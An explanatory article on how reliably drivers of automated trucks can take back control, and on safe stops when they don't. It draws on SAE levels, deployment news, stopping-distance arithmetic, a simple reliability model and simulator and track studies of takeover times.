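# Driver Takeover and Safe Stops in Automated Trucks: How Reliable They Are and What They Mean for Working Hours

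## Who drives an automated truck, and what a handover is

An automated truck is a heavy goods vehicle with an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that can do all the driving for at least part of a journey, including steering, braking, and watching and reacting to traffic. Its developer designs the system for particular roads, speeds and weather. These are its operating conditions, or operational design domain, and it cannot drive outside them. The system can also fail within them. In either case, a truck that may weigh 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes) is moving along a public road and must be driven some other way or brought to a stop.

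A person in the cab can take back control from the automated driving system, and the whole transfer is called a handover. Alternatively, the truck can stop without human help. This is a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre. Hauliers have a commercial interest in how well each works, because the law limits how long a commercial driver may drive and be on duty. A person who could rest while the truck drove itself might be able to stay on the road longer. That would be reasonable only if the resting person could still take over when needed, or if the truck never needed them to.

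### One motorway trip at three levels

J3016, a document published by the engineering society SAE International, sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5. Levels 0 and 1 leave all or most of the driving to the human, and a Level 5 system could drive anywhere a human can. The arguments about trucks concern Levels 2, 3 and 4.

Suppose a loaded truck joins a motorway at dusk and drives for three hours to an exit near its depot. Halfway there, a stone breaks one of its front sensors.

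At Level 2 the truck has driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control combined with lane centring. That example comes from *Human Factors Considerations in Commercial Motor Vehicle Automated Driving Systems*, a simulator study plan from the US trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA). The system steers and holds the speed, but the driver must watch the road for the full three hours. When the stone hits, a warning may or may not sound, and the driver has to notice that the truck is drifting and correct it. The definition of Level 2 does not require the system to intervene if the driver is looking at a phone.

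At Level 3, an automated driving system drives the truck on the motorway, and the person behind the wheel may look away. If a sensor breaks, the system issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving, which UN rules call a transition demand. The person is the fallback, but if they don't respond, the system may still try to reduce the danger. According to a commentary on J3016 from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the usual example of a Level 3 system at least stops the vehicle but does not consistently get it onto the hard shoulder.

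At Level 4 the system must deal with the broken sensor by itself. It must bring the truck to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state, even if the person in the cab is reading or asleep, or the cab is empty.

The line between Levels 3 and 4 is less clear than this suggests, because J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the failure and the circumstances. If any stop the system can manage is good enough, a system that can only stop in its lane always reaches its own minimal risk condition. Every Level 3 system that stops when the driver fails to respond would then count as Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society gloss proposes judging a stop against what the truck could have done on that road with a fully working automated driving system. If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane may be the best any system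 could do. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, a working system would have reached the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is a failure even if the damaged system could do no better. This test is a proposal and not the wording of J3016, but it is usable. Under it, the developer of a Level 4 system promises that the truck will reach the shoulder wherever the truck and the road allow it, while the developer of a Level 3 system relies on a human to get there.

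A level describes what a feature does, not who is in the cab. A truck with a Level 4 system can have a professional driver at the wheel for years while the developer tests it. According to the gloss, the level a developer is aiming for can also differ from the level at which the feature actually functions, and the difference matters legally.

### Four people who are easy to confuse

| Person in the cab | What does the driving | Must they watch the road? | Must they take over? |
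|---|---|---|---|
| Driver using driver assistance (Level 2) | The driver, with help from the system | Yes, throughout | Yes, at any moment, with or without a warning |
| Safety operator (automated system under test) | The automated driving system | Yes, throughout | Yes, whenever they judge it necessary |
| Fallback-ready user (Level 3) | The automated driving system | No | Yes, when a takeover request comes |
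| Occupant of a Level 4 truck | The automated driving system | No | Never |

A safety operator is a trained person whose job is to catch the mistakes of a system that will eventually run without an operator. To other road users, they look the same as a driver using driver assistance, since both sit behind the wheel and watch the road. A developer's record of crash-free test miles with a safety operator aboard therefore reflects both the software's performance and the operator's vigilance.

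A fallback-ready user may stop watching the road but must stay fit to drive at short notice, which presumably rules out sleep. An occupant of a Level 4 truck has no such duty. Most proposals for letting a driver rest while the truck is moving depend on which of these two roles the person in the cab has.

The industry's own terms blur these roles, because a truck can be called driverless when software drives it and still have someone in the driver's seat. Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company, began hauling freight in Texas in May 2025 with trucks it called driverless. Less than three weeks later, Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) reported that the company was moving an "observer" from the rear of the cab into the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks. The software continued to do the driving.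 Aurora's newer trucks sometimes have a person in the back seat. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), this is a roadside assistance specialist who comes along on longer routes to help with practical problems and does not monitor the driving, which makes the specialist an occupant in the table's terms.

Drivers themselves can be confused about their role, with worse consequences. FMCSA cites early research in which some truck drivers did not understand what the automated technology in their vehicles could do, and either relied on it too heavily or stopped using it.

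### What happens in a handover

A handover begins when the automated driving system detects a limit. This might be a failed sensor, roadworks, rain heavier than the developer designed for, or the end of the approved road. If the system misses the limit, it sends no takeover request, and a person who has properly stopped watching the road has no reason to look up.

Next the system issues the takeover request by sound, light, vibration or a combination. The takeover time runs from the request until the person starts driving manually. The time budget runs from the same moment until the system stops driving or the truck reaches the hazard. If the takeover time is longer than the time budget, nobody is driving when the time budget ends.

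The person then has to put down whatever they were holding and look at the road. They move their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals, perhaps after pulling the seat forward. They also have to work out how fast the truck is travelling, whether there is a car alongside the trailer, and why the system stopped driving. Finally, they have to steady the truck in its lane at a sensible speed, without jerking the wheel. FMCSA divides this work into physical, visual and cognitive parts, which may finish in a different order. For example, a startled driver may grab the wheel before understanding what is happening.

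For that reason, a short takeover time is weak evidence of a good handover. The measurement ends when manual driving starts, but the driver may still be confused or the truck still weaving. Under the FMCSA plan, researchers would record steering, braking and eye movements in a truck simulator. They would also question drivers between scenarios about the other vehicles and the road signs they had just passed, to see what they had noticed.

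Little was known about drivers of automated trucks when FMCSA wrote the plan, some time after September 2022. The plan called for about 100 commercial drivers, half of them using a simulated Level 3 truck. One of its open questions was the minimum warning time a driver needs before taking over. The agency's review had found very little research on trucks with automated driving systems, as most existing work was on passenger cars. FMCSA doubts that the car results apply directly to trucks, because truck drivers have more training, work under stricter rules about distraction, and do different things at the wheel besides driving.

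A handover is much harder when it can't be predicted. On the motorway trip, the exit near the depot calls for a planned handover. The system can locate the exit on its map long before the truck gets there, so it can issue the request early and repeat it, and the driver can finish a meal first. The broken sensor calls for an unplanned handover, and the time budget then depends on what still works and on the traffic, neither of which the driver controls. Some events can lead to either kind. Heavy rain, for example, may be forecast an hour ahead or arrive without warning.

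A developer can also avoid the unplanned handover at speed. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* describes a test in which a truck loses its front centre lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The fault-management software classes the loss as a possible critical safety risk. The truck switches on its hazard lights and slows down while the software searches for a wide enough shoulder, and then it pulls over and stops. The human operator on board takes control only after the truck has stopped, and can take as long as they like before merging back onto the highway. A follow-up post in the same series adds that some faults may require the truck to stop immediately, wherever it is. These are the company's descriptions of how its system should work, with one staged example, and they give no success rate.

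### Who is in the cab in late 2026

The most prominent American developers are removing the person who would take over, rather than trying to perfect the handover. Aurora and Kodiak AI, a California company, both want trucks that run with the cab empty, which would leave no fallback-ready user. Aurora relies instead on duplicated equipment, including a secondary computer that can take over if the primary one fails, and on software that constantly checks the truck's condition.

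In July 2026, Aurora launched its second-generation trucks, which are built on International tractors and need no human in the cab. Its network then had ten driverless routes across the southern United States, between cities such as Dallas, Houston, El Paso and Phoenix, according to Aurora (2026). At the end of July, the chief executive, Chris Urmson, said 25 trucks were in operation, of which only "a handful" were the new Internationals, as Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reported. The company expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, but the schedule is tight. On 28 October, it had a little over 20 built and waiting to join the fleet, and it did not expect to reach a production rate of 20 a week until early December, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*.

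Aurora's trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. Not all of those miles were covered with nobody aboard, because observers had returned to the driver's seat in May 2025.

Kodiak already runs trucks with no one aboard away from the long-haul highways. In the middle of the year, 35 of its trucks were working commercially without a human aboard in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region, according to Kodiak AI (2026). Its highway trucks still carried people that autumn. Kodiak and the haulier Charger made their first delivery on the 435-mile route between Dallas and Laredo on 8 September, and The Trucker's *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo* quotes the company as saying that a safety driver sits behind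 the wheel. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Kodiak says its trucks complete the Dallas–Houston route without the observer taking control, and that it plans to remove the observer by the end of 2026.

Before it does so, Kodiak wants to finish its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can operate safely in a defined setting. It put the work at 93 per cent complete at the end of August and 96 per cent a month later. These percentages measure how much of the argument and evidence is in place, not how safe the truck is. On 1 December, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the highway debut as approaching.

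Some manufacturers are moving more slowly. Paccar's chief executive said in July that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its automated trucks, Transport Topics reported. Volvo's automated-truck business began carrying customers' freight between Dallas and Houston in the spring. It plans its first driverless runs for early 2027, which implies that someone will be in the cab until then.

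Federal rules are also changing to accommodate trucks with no one in the cab. When a truck stops on a highway shoulder, its driver normally has to get out and set warning triangles around it, which can't happen without a driver. In October 2026 FMCSA granted operators of Level 4 trucks an exemption until October 2031 that lets them use flashing beacons on the cab instead, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026). The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, called this a troubling precedent and said there was no substitute for a well-trained driver.

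California keeps a human at the wheel for longer. Until this year, developers could not test or deploy automated vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds in the state, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. Rules allowing both took effect in part on 28 April 2026, the day the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer must test first with a safety operator at the wheel and then without one before it may apply to deploy the trucks commercially. At least 26 other states have less prescriptive frameworks, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*.

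Trade publications disagree about how far the trucks must travel in testing. FreightWaves reports 500,000 miles before deployment, 100,000 of them in California. Trucking Dive reports 500,000 miles in each of the two testing phases, or a million in all. Trucking Dive's figure fits better with the requirement for light vehicles, which FreightWaves puts at 50,000 miles per phase. If that figure is right, a developer starting in California must complete 500,000 miles with a trained person at the wheel before it can test a truck without one.

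## The time and distance a handover needs

At 65 mph, a truck covers about 29 metres every second. If it holds that speed while the driver puts down a phone, finds the pedals and works out what is happening, a 10-second handover uses about 290 metres of road, a 30-second one uses 870 metres and a one-minute one uses 1.7 kilometres. Ten seconds is a realistic starting point because *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers of its cars that long to take over.

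After that the truck may still have to stop. Its braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. From 65 mph, the distance is about 105 metres with hard braking for a loaded truck (4 m/s²) and about 210 metres with gentle braking on a dry road (2 m/s²). The totals below are for a driver who starts braking only as the time budget runs out.

| Time budget | Distance covered at 65 mph | Total with hard braking (4 m/s²) | Total with gentle braking (2 m/s²) |
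|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 290 m | 400 m | 500 m |
| 30 s | 870 m | 980 m | 1,080 m |
| 60 s | 1,740 m | 1,850 m | 1,950 m |

The hard-braking figure is close to the minimum the law requires of a truck's brakes. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, requires about 99 per cent of new heavy tractors to stop within 250 feet (76 metres) from 60 mph when fully loaded, an average deceleration of 4.7 m/s².

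Estimates for real roads are longer. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), a driving dataset from the truck developer Torc Robotics and Princeton University, puts the stopping distance of a loaded truck at more than 150 to 200 metres from 120 km/h (75 mph). *Long stopping distances* (2016), a page of safety advice, gives almost two football fields (about 180 metres) in good conditions. *SpotNet* (2024), a paper on long-range sensing, gives nearly 230 metres for a heavy load on a wet or icy road. These figures are for different speeds and surfaces, and some probably include the driver's reaction time. The 230-metre figure looks too short for ice, because braking from 65 mph takes 420 metres if the tyres can manage only 1 m/s² of deceleration. FMCSA (2021) used more than 800 brake tests, all with unbraked trailers, to estimate how much stopping distance varies between trucks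 and between stops.

A truck can shorten all these distances by slowing down as soon as it issues the takeover request. If it slows at 1 m/s² during a 10-second time budget, it covers 240 metres instead of 290. It can then stop gently in another 90 metres, which reduces the total from 500 metres to 330.

### How far ahead the sensors reach

If the hazard is a stationary object on the road, the truck's sensors have to detect it before the handover can begin. The distance available for the handover is the sensor range minus the braking distance.

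| Sensor range | Travel time at 65 mph | Left for the handover, hard braking | Left for the handover, gentle braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 6.9 s | 3.3 s | None |
| 250 m | 8.6 s | 5.0 s | 1.3 s |
| 450 m | 15.5 s | 11.9 s | 8.2 s |
| 1,000 m | 34.4 s | 30.8 s | 27.1 s |

The first row is roughly the limit of conventional lidar according to Aurora's *FirstLight Lidar on a chip*, though Aurora sells an alternative to it. The second is the minimum for highway driving above 100 km/h according to *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception* (Palladin, Brucker and colleagues, 2025). *Towards Long-Range 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) gives a higher minimum for trucks, at more than 300 metres. Both minimums are for a system that does its own braking, and neither leaves much time to bring in a human.

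The last two rows of the table are for Aurora's own lidar. In January 2026 it reached more than 450 metres, with a 1,000-metre version to follow, according to Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026). Transport Topics reported that the second-generation trucks launched that July have sensors that reach up to a kilometre. In the presentation *Autonomous Trucking*, Ezzy (2026), Aurora's head of government relations, describes the kilometre as "more than 34 seconds of planning horizon". That matches the travel time in the table, but the kilometre includes the distance needed for braking.

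The American manual for commercial drivers recommends looking 12 to 15 seconds ahead, or about a quarter of a mile (400 metres), according to Power Progress' *AEye debuts compact, high-range Lidar for Class 8 autonomy* (2025). A lidar with a range of 450 metres therefore reaches about as far as drivers are advised to look.

Detecting something is also easier than recognising it. Lidar returns become sparse with distance, and at 400 metres a stalled car may appear as only a few points. When Ghilotti and colleagues ran leading perception models on their truck data, performance on three-dimensional tasks fell by 31 to 99 per cent beyond 150 metres, a distance a truck at 65 mph covers in about five seconds. These were published research models designed around city driving, so the result doesn't measure the software in Aurora's or Torc's trucks, but it does mean that a sensor's advertised range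 is an upper limit on the warning it can give.

### Which limits a system can announce early

A time budget of one minute requires nearly two kilometres of notice, which is beyond the range of any of these sensors. The notice must therefore come from another source, usually a map, which can show where the approved road ends and where roadworks have been reported. The doctoral thesis *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) classes both situations, along with severe weather, as planned, low-urgency takeovers.

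Weather doesn't always fit there. On Aurora's routes in Texas and Arizona, a dust storm can cut visibility to almost nothing in seconds.

Some hazards can't be detected early because something blocks the sensors' view. Aurora calls these "late reveal" cases, such as a pedestrian stepping into view or a vehicle cutting across traffic. If a car pulls out 80 metres ahead, the truck reaches it in less than three seconds, and a hard stop needs 105 metres. A takeover request is useless here, so the automated driving system has to brake or steer by itself. Liang therefore excludes sudden obstacles and braking vehicles from her work on time budgets and treats them as matters for automated fallback.

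Sensors and computers can fail anywhere on the road, so a map cannot be used to predict these failures. Drivers therefore have plenty of time to take over mainly in planned handovers, which are already easier.

### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

Many experiments with cars use a time budget of 7 seconds. Suppose a truck travelling at 65 mph is 7 seconds from a stationary obstacle and has no free lane to move into. A driver who takes over after 2.7 seconds has about 125 metres left and can stop by braking at 3.4 m/s², which is firm but within the truck's ability. A driver who takes over after 5 seconds has 58 metres left and would need to brake at 7.3 m/s², well beyond the 4.7 m/s² that the federal rule implies. Braking at 4.7 m/s², the truck would still be going nearly 40 mph when it reached the obstacle.

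The first driver's takeover time is close to the average. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) give 2.72 seconds as the average of the mean takeover times in earlier work. They warn against designing for the mean because takeover times are right-skewed, with most people responding fairly quickly and a minority taking far longer. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers' times must vary more widely.

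Two groups of drivers can have the same average takeover time but differ greatly in how often they take too long. In an invented example, both groups average 3 seconds, and their times follow a lognormal distribution, a standard right-skewed curve. The first group's times have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, and 0.07 per cent of its takeovers last longer than 10 seconds. The second group's standard deviation is 0.8, and 2.8 per cent of its takeovers last that long, so it misses a 10-second time budget about 40 times as often. A developer who compared medians would wrongly choose the second group, because its median is 2.2 seconds and the first group's is 2.8.

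Small experiments are unlikely to capture this tail. In a 2025 car simulator study, Liang and colleagues put 57 people through nine takeovers each, and nobody crashed. If each driver is counted once, no crashes among 57 drivers is still statistically compatible with a true crash rate of about 5 per cent. The repeated trials add less evidence than they seem to, because nine takeovers by one alert volunteer are a poor guide to how a different person would perform at four in the morning.

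A longer time budget makes late takeovers rarer. In the invented group with the wider spread of takeover times, doubling the budget from 10 to 20 seconds cuts the share of late takeovers from 2.8 to 0.3 per cent. Extra time doesn't help a driver who has collapsed or is sleeping through the alarm, so in those cases the truck needs to make a safe stop.

### How long the time budget should be

Researchers usually build a time budget from the takeover time and a buffer for dealing with the hazard afterwards. Tanshi and Söffker (2024), in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, define the buffer as the time needed to complete the manoeuvre. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 130 km/h, they allowed 4 seconds to take over and 2 seconds to manoeuvre on a driver's first attempt, then 3 seconds and 1 second on later attempts, because people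 are quicker with practice. They compared these budgets with a fixed 7 seconds in a simulator study of 83 people and concluded that 7 seconds suited two of their three scenarios. Their proposed formula also includes the driver's response time and experience and the demands of the scenario. Warning pictures on a head-up display slowed takeovers, so they recommend adding the time it takes to look at the picture.

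In their review, Liang and colleagues found recommended time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. The buffer, which is the time left after the driver takes over, averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. In their own simulator study, results levelled off at a similar buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. This evidence is weakened by the fact that every driver had the same 7-second budget. A long buffer therefore meant that the driver had reacted fast, and fast drivers may do better for other reasons. Buffers much above 6 seconds were also hardly possible, so the study can't show whether 10 seconds would be better. The drivers wanted more time. Liang and colleagues fitted a line to their preferences: preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds. By this formula, a driver who takes 3 seconds to respond would like a budget of nearly 9 seconds.

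*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* is more useful to a safety engineer because it models the probability of a crash as well as the takeover time. It uses data from 753 simulated takeovers to predict both from the time budget, traffic density, the driver's age and other factors.

All of this concerns cars, and mostly drivers who could avoid the hazard by changing lanes. A truck that has to stop in its lane needs a different buffer. At 65 mph, a 6-second buffer is 174 metres, and stopping within that distance requires braking at 2.4 m/s². That is comfortable on a dry road but may be impossible on a wet one.

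Giving drivers as much time as the map or the sensors permit has drawbacks. In earlier work by Tanshi and Söffker, drivers who had 8 seconds in fairly simple situations put off responding. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may also take the request for a false alarm. A system that must warn earlier has to act on less certain information, so more of its requests will be unnecessary. And if the cause is a fault, allowing more time means the truck drives for longer with damaged equipment.

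Liang and colleagues hypothesize that the trade-off follows an inverted U, in which outcomes improve with more time, peak and then decline. They have not measured this curve. Even in their account, the decline is gentle and mainly affects comfort and efficiency, while safety stays high, so too little time is clearly the worse mistake. When the limit is marked on the map, a system can avoid much of the problem by giving an early notice that needs no action and then a separate request to take over.

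### A simple reliability model

A takeover request can end in harm in two ways. The driver may not respond, and the safe stop may then fail. Or the driver may respond and drive badly. A short formula puts the two together:

harmful events per million miles = r × (n × q × h1 + b × h2)

- r is the number of takeover requests per million miles
- n is the share of requests that get no response in time
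- q is the share of safe stops that fail
- b is the share of requests that end in a poor takeover
- h1 is the chance that a failed safe stop causes harm
- h2 is the chance that a poor takeover causes harm

As an illustration with invented values, let r = 100, n = 0.02, q = 0.05 and b = 0.03. In a million miles, the truck issues 100 requests, and drivers fail to answer two of them. One safe stop in 20 fails, which gives 0.1 failed stops per million miles, or one every ten million miles. There are also three poor takeovers per million miles.

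Poor takeovers are thus 30 times as common as failed stops. A failed stop is presumably more dangerous, since nobody is driving, but it would have to be 30 times as likely to cause harm for failed stops to cause harm as often as poor takeovers. For example, if half of all failed stops hurt someone or damaged something, poor takeovers would still cause harm more often if more than one in 60 did so.

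Even a perfect safe stop, with q at zero, wouldn't prevent those three poor takeovers, because it starts only when the driver doesn't respond. Once the driver turns the wheel or presses the brake, the system treats the handover as complete and stops driving, whether or not the driver has understood the situation. Fewer requests would help with both routes, as would features that stay active after the handover, such as automatic emergency braking.

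The system could also be stricter about accepting a takeover. Suppose it kept control until the driver had both hands on the wheel and had looked at the road for a few seconds, and that this turned all three poor takeovers into attempted safe stops. At the same 5 per cent failure rate, those attempts would add only 0.15 failed stops. No real check would catch every poor takeover, and a driver who has seen something the sensors missed must still be able to intervene at once.

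A safe stop that is reliable enough as a backup for a driver may fail far too often in a truck without one. When the cab is empty, n is 1 and b is 0, so all 100 requests become safe stops. With q still at 0.05, five of them fail per million miles, 50 times as many as before. To get back to 0.1 failures per million miles, the developer would have to cut q to 0.001 or build a system that reaches its limits much less often.

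The formula counts only the limits that the system detects, so r excludes hazards the system misses completely. It also treats every successful safe stop as harmless, although other traffic can hit a truck stopped in a lane or on the shoulder.

### When the driver and the safe stop fail together

Multiplying n by q is valid only if the two are independent, and fog is a good reason to doubt that they are. Fog shortens the sensors' range, so the system reaches its limit sooner and the driver has less time to take over. The driver also needs longer to work out where the other vehicles are, because they are harder to see. More drivers therefore miss the deadline, which raises n. The truck also has to find a shoulder using the same weakened sensors, which raises q. This is reasoning from how the parts work, and the size of the effect is an open question.

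If 10 of the same 100 requests come in fog, more stops can fail even though the averages are unchanged. Suppose drivers miss 1 per cent of requests in clear weather and 11 per cent in fog, while 2 per cent of safe stops would fail in clear weather and 32 per cent in fog. Averaged over all requests, n is still 0.02 and q is still 0.05, and using these averages gives 0.1 failed stops per million miles. The correct figure is 0.37, nearly all of it from the fog.

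Other causes can link the two failures in the same way. For example, an electrical fault might silence the alarm and weaken the brakes' control system at the same time. This risk is one reason to duplicate equipment.

Slowing down counteracts both. At 45 mph, a 10-second handover followed by gentle braking takes about 300 metres instead of 500. Aurora says its trucks slow down when fog or dust cuts visibility, then leave the highway or pull over if conditions get bad enough. To estimate q accurately, a developer has to test safe stops in the weather in which drivers are most likely to miss the request, because clear-day tests, however many, don't measure q.

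## Takeover experiments with alert drivers

To put numbers into this model, a developer needs to know how often drivers respond too late and how often they respond in time but drive badly. Experiments with rested volunteers give close to best-case figures for both. *Taking Back the Wheel* (Zhang, 2021), a doctoral thesis, pooled 129 studies of takeover time, only three of which involved trucks. The truck experiments described here are small, but they cover two very different situations. A Dutch team let drivers take as long as they liked, while a German team told them to act at once.

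### Truck drivers with no deadline

Zhang and her colleagues worked at TNO, a Dutch research institute, with a moving simulator built around a DAF truck cab. Their first experiment put 22 professional drivers in the second truck of a platoon, a convoy in which the following truck drives itself close behind the lead truck. The simulated trucks travelled at 80 km/h with a gap of 0.8 seconds, or about 18 metres, so the lead truck blocked the drivers' view of the lane ahead.

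Each driver made several trips. On one they watched the road for four minutes, on another they used a handheld tablet for eight minutes, and on a third they rested with their eyes closed for eight minutes. A sound and a text message then prompted them to take over, and they pressed a button on the steering wheel when they felt ready. Drivers had no time limit, so the results reflect a comfortable pace rather than the fastest possible.

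| Activity before the request | Mean time until the hands moved | Mean time from then to the button | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 0.78 s | 1.67 s | 2.45 s | 0.53 s | 3.80 s |
| Handheld tablet | 0.91 s | 4.61 s | 5.53 s | 1.39 s | 8.54 s |
| Eyes closed | 1.89 s | 3.53 s | 5.42 s | 2.44 s | 11.31 s |

Over all three activities the average was 4.45 seconds, and 95 per cent of takeovers took less than 8.5 seconds.

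The tablet hardly delayed drivers' first movement, but it slowed them afterwards because they had to put it down. In the video recordings, drivers who moved their hands straight to the wheel took about 2 seconds. Those who first put down the tablet took 4.5 seconds, and the two who also had to put on or take off their glasses took 5.4. The six drivers who had leaned back to rest and had to adjust their seats took 5.7 seconds on average.

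Average takeover times were nearly the same after using the tablet and after resting with closed eyes, but the tails of the two distributions were very different. If both sets of times follow the lognormal curve from the earlier example, about 0.6 per cent of takeovers would last longer than 10 seconds after using the tablet, against 5 per cent after resting with closed eyes. These percentages are extrapolated from fewer than 25 drivers. At least one of the resting drivers seemed to have fallen asleep, so closed eyes alone may not explain the longer tail.

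The team then repeated the experiment with 22 other professional drivers and fixed the tablet to the centre console. With the tablet mounted, these drivers resumed control 2.8 seconds sooner than the first group had with it in their hands. A truck at 80 km/h travels about 60 metres in that time. The mount may not explain the whole difference, since the second group also had a different task, searching grids of arrows for one that pointed up. Across all activities, the second group took an average of 2.99 seconds to resume control. Its slowest driver took 13.27 seconds, again after resting with closed eyes.

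Some trips tested whether drivers who had pressed the button were ready to drive. In the first experiment, the leading truck braked hard three seconds after the takeover, losing about 36 km/h in two seconds. The driver's own truck had no collision warning or braking assistance. All the drivers avoided a crash, and their average braking reaction time was 1.07 seconds. Drivers who had been using the tablet came within 2.0 seconds of a collision on average, compared with 2.4 seconds for those who had been watching the road, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

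The second experiment was harsher because the lead vehicle braked as soon as the driver pressed the button. One driver, who had been resting with his eyes closed, reacted too late and hit the lead vehicle.

The first group also faced an unexpected system failure and had to avoid a stationary truck that suddenly came into view. All of them avoided it, but none had been doing anything else when the system failed.

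### Truck drivers told to act at once

Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020) studied takeovers in a real truck for *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*. They fitted a Mercedes-Benz Actros with a prototype Level 3 system and used it among other vehicles on a high-speed oval track at Papenburg, Germany. Two of the three researchers worked for Daimler Truck, which has an interest in the results. The researchers recruited 27 professional drivers but analysed only 20, all men, mainly because of faults in matching the eye-tracking data to the truck's data.

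The truck drove itself on the four-kilometre straights at about 90 km/h, and the drivers steered through the steep curves themselves. On the straights they could play a geography quiz on a fixed tablet. They faced three kinds of takeover request:

- At the end of a straight, a yellow warning counted down 10 seconds to the curve.
- Anywhere on a straight, a red warning told the driver to take over immediately, although the truck went on driving normally.
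- Sometimes the red warning came with a jerk of the steering, which turned the wheel by about 19 degrees and moved the truck roughly 20 centimetres to the right.

The table covers takeovers that began with the driver's hands off the wheel in the main part of the experiment. A turning force of at least 1 newton-metre on the steering wheel or a 5 per cent movement of a pedal counted as a first reaction.

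| Request | Takeovers | Mean time to hands on wheel | Mean time to first reaction | Standard deviation of first reaction | Slowest first reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, with countdown | 67 | 0.71 s | 1.22 s | 0.40 s | 2.31 s |
| Red, normal driving | 53 | 0.77 s | 1.11 s | 0.47 s | 2.31 s |
| Red, with steering jerk | 42 | 0.71 s | 0.84 s | 0.23 s | 1.58 s |

The overall mean was 1.09 seconds, about a quarter of the average in the first Dutch experiment. Lotz and colleagues consider these times about as fast as drivers can manage in such situations and offer them as a reference for good conditions.

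Training sped up drivers' first reactions, which were significantly quicker in the main part of the experiment than in the seven practice takeovers each driver did beforehand. Expecting a warning had less effect. Drivers knew that the yellow warning would come before the curve, and in about half of those takeovers they were already looking at the road when it sounded, but their first reactions were no faster than after an unexpected red warning. Replacing the expected yellow warning with a red one on the last straight also made no significant difference. With only 20 drivers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

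They also found no significant difference between drivers who had been playing the quiz in the last two seconds and those who had not. This doesn't fit well with other research. The researchers suggest that drivers who could choose whether to play were less absorbed than volunteers who were assigned a task.

Several differences explain the gap between the Dutch and German averages. The German drivers heard an urgent tone, had nothing in their hands and had practised a lot. Their timing also ended earlier in the takeover, once they applied 1 newton-metre of torque to the steering wheel. On a wheel 45 centimetres across, that is about the pull of a half-litre bottle of water hung from the rim, so a driver could pass the threshold before steering in any particular direction. The Dutch drivers were timed until they had decided they were ready and pressed a button.

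The two sets of results show that drivers need at least about one second to take over, and can take more than ten at a comfortable pace. Neither team tested truck drivers who were holding something when an urgent request came, which is likely to happen in a Level 3 truck because the driver will probably pick up a phone.

### How far car results apply to trucks

The Dutch team ran the same experiment with 18 car drivers, which allows a rough check of FMCSA's doubt about applying car results to trucks. They used the same simulator, with a BMW in place of the truck cab. The simulated cars travelled at 100 km/h, and the drivers were on average about eight years younger than the truck drivers.

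The car drivers took over in 3.78 seconds on average and the truck drivers in 4.45, but the difference was not statistically significant. The slowest car driver took 9.56 seconds. When using a handheld tablet, car drivers averaged 4.4 seconds and truck drivers 5.5.

Zhang attributes most of the truck drivers' delay to what they had to do with their hands. Several had to change their glasses, and some took longer to shut down the tablet. After resting, a number of truck drivers had to adjust their seats, but only one car driver did, and only slightly. A truck cab also has more room to recline a seat or put a tablet out of reach.

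Once they were driving, truck drivers who had been using the tablet reacted to the vehicle ahead braking in 1.03 seconds on average, compared with 1.86 for the car drivers. The truck drivers also braked less sharply. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups differed in age and speed as well as training. It suggests that car studies are a fair guide to a truck driver's overall takeover time when the hands are free, but that they may underestimate the time needed to put things away and get back into position.

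### What makes takeovers slower or faster

The 129 studies in Zhang's meta-analysis supplied 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. The review by Liang and colleagues has the same average (2.72 seconds), range and number of observations, so the two reviews should not count as independent evidence.

The meta-analysis is more useful where it compares conditions within the same study, because this removes many differences in equipment and instructions. Nearly all of these results are for car drivers.

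| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

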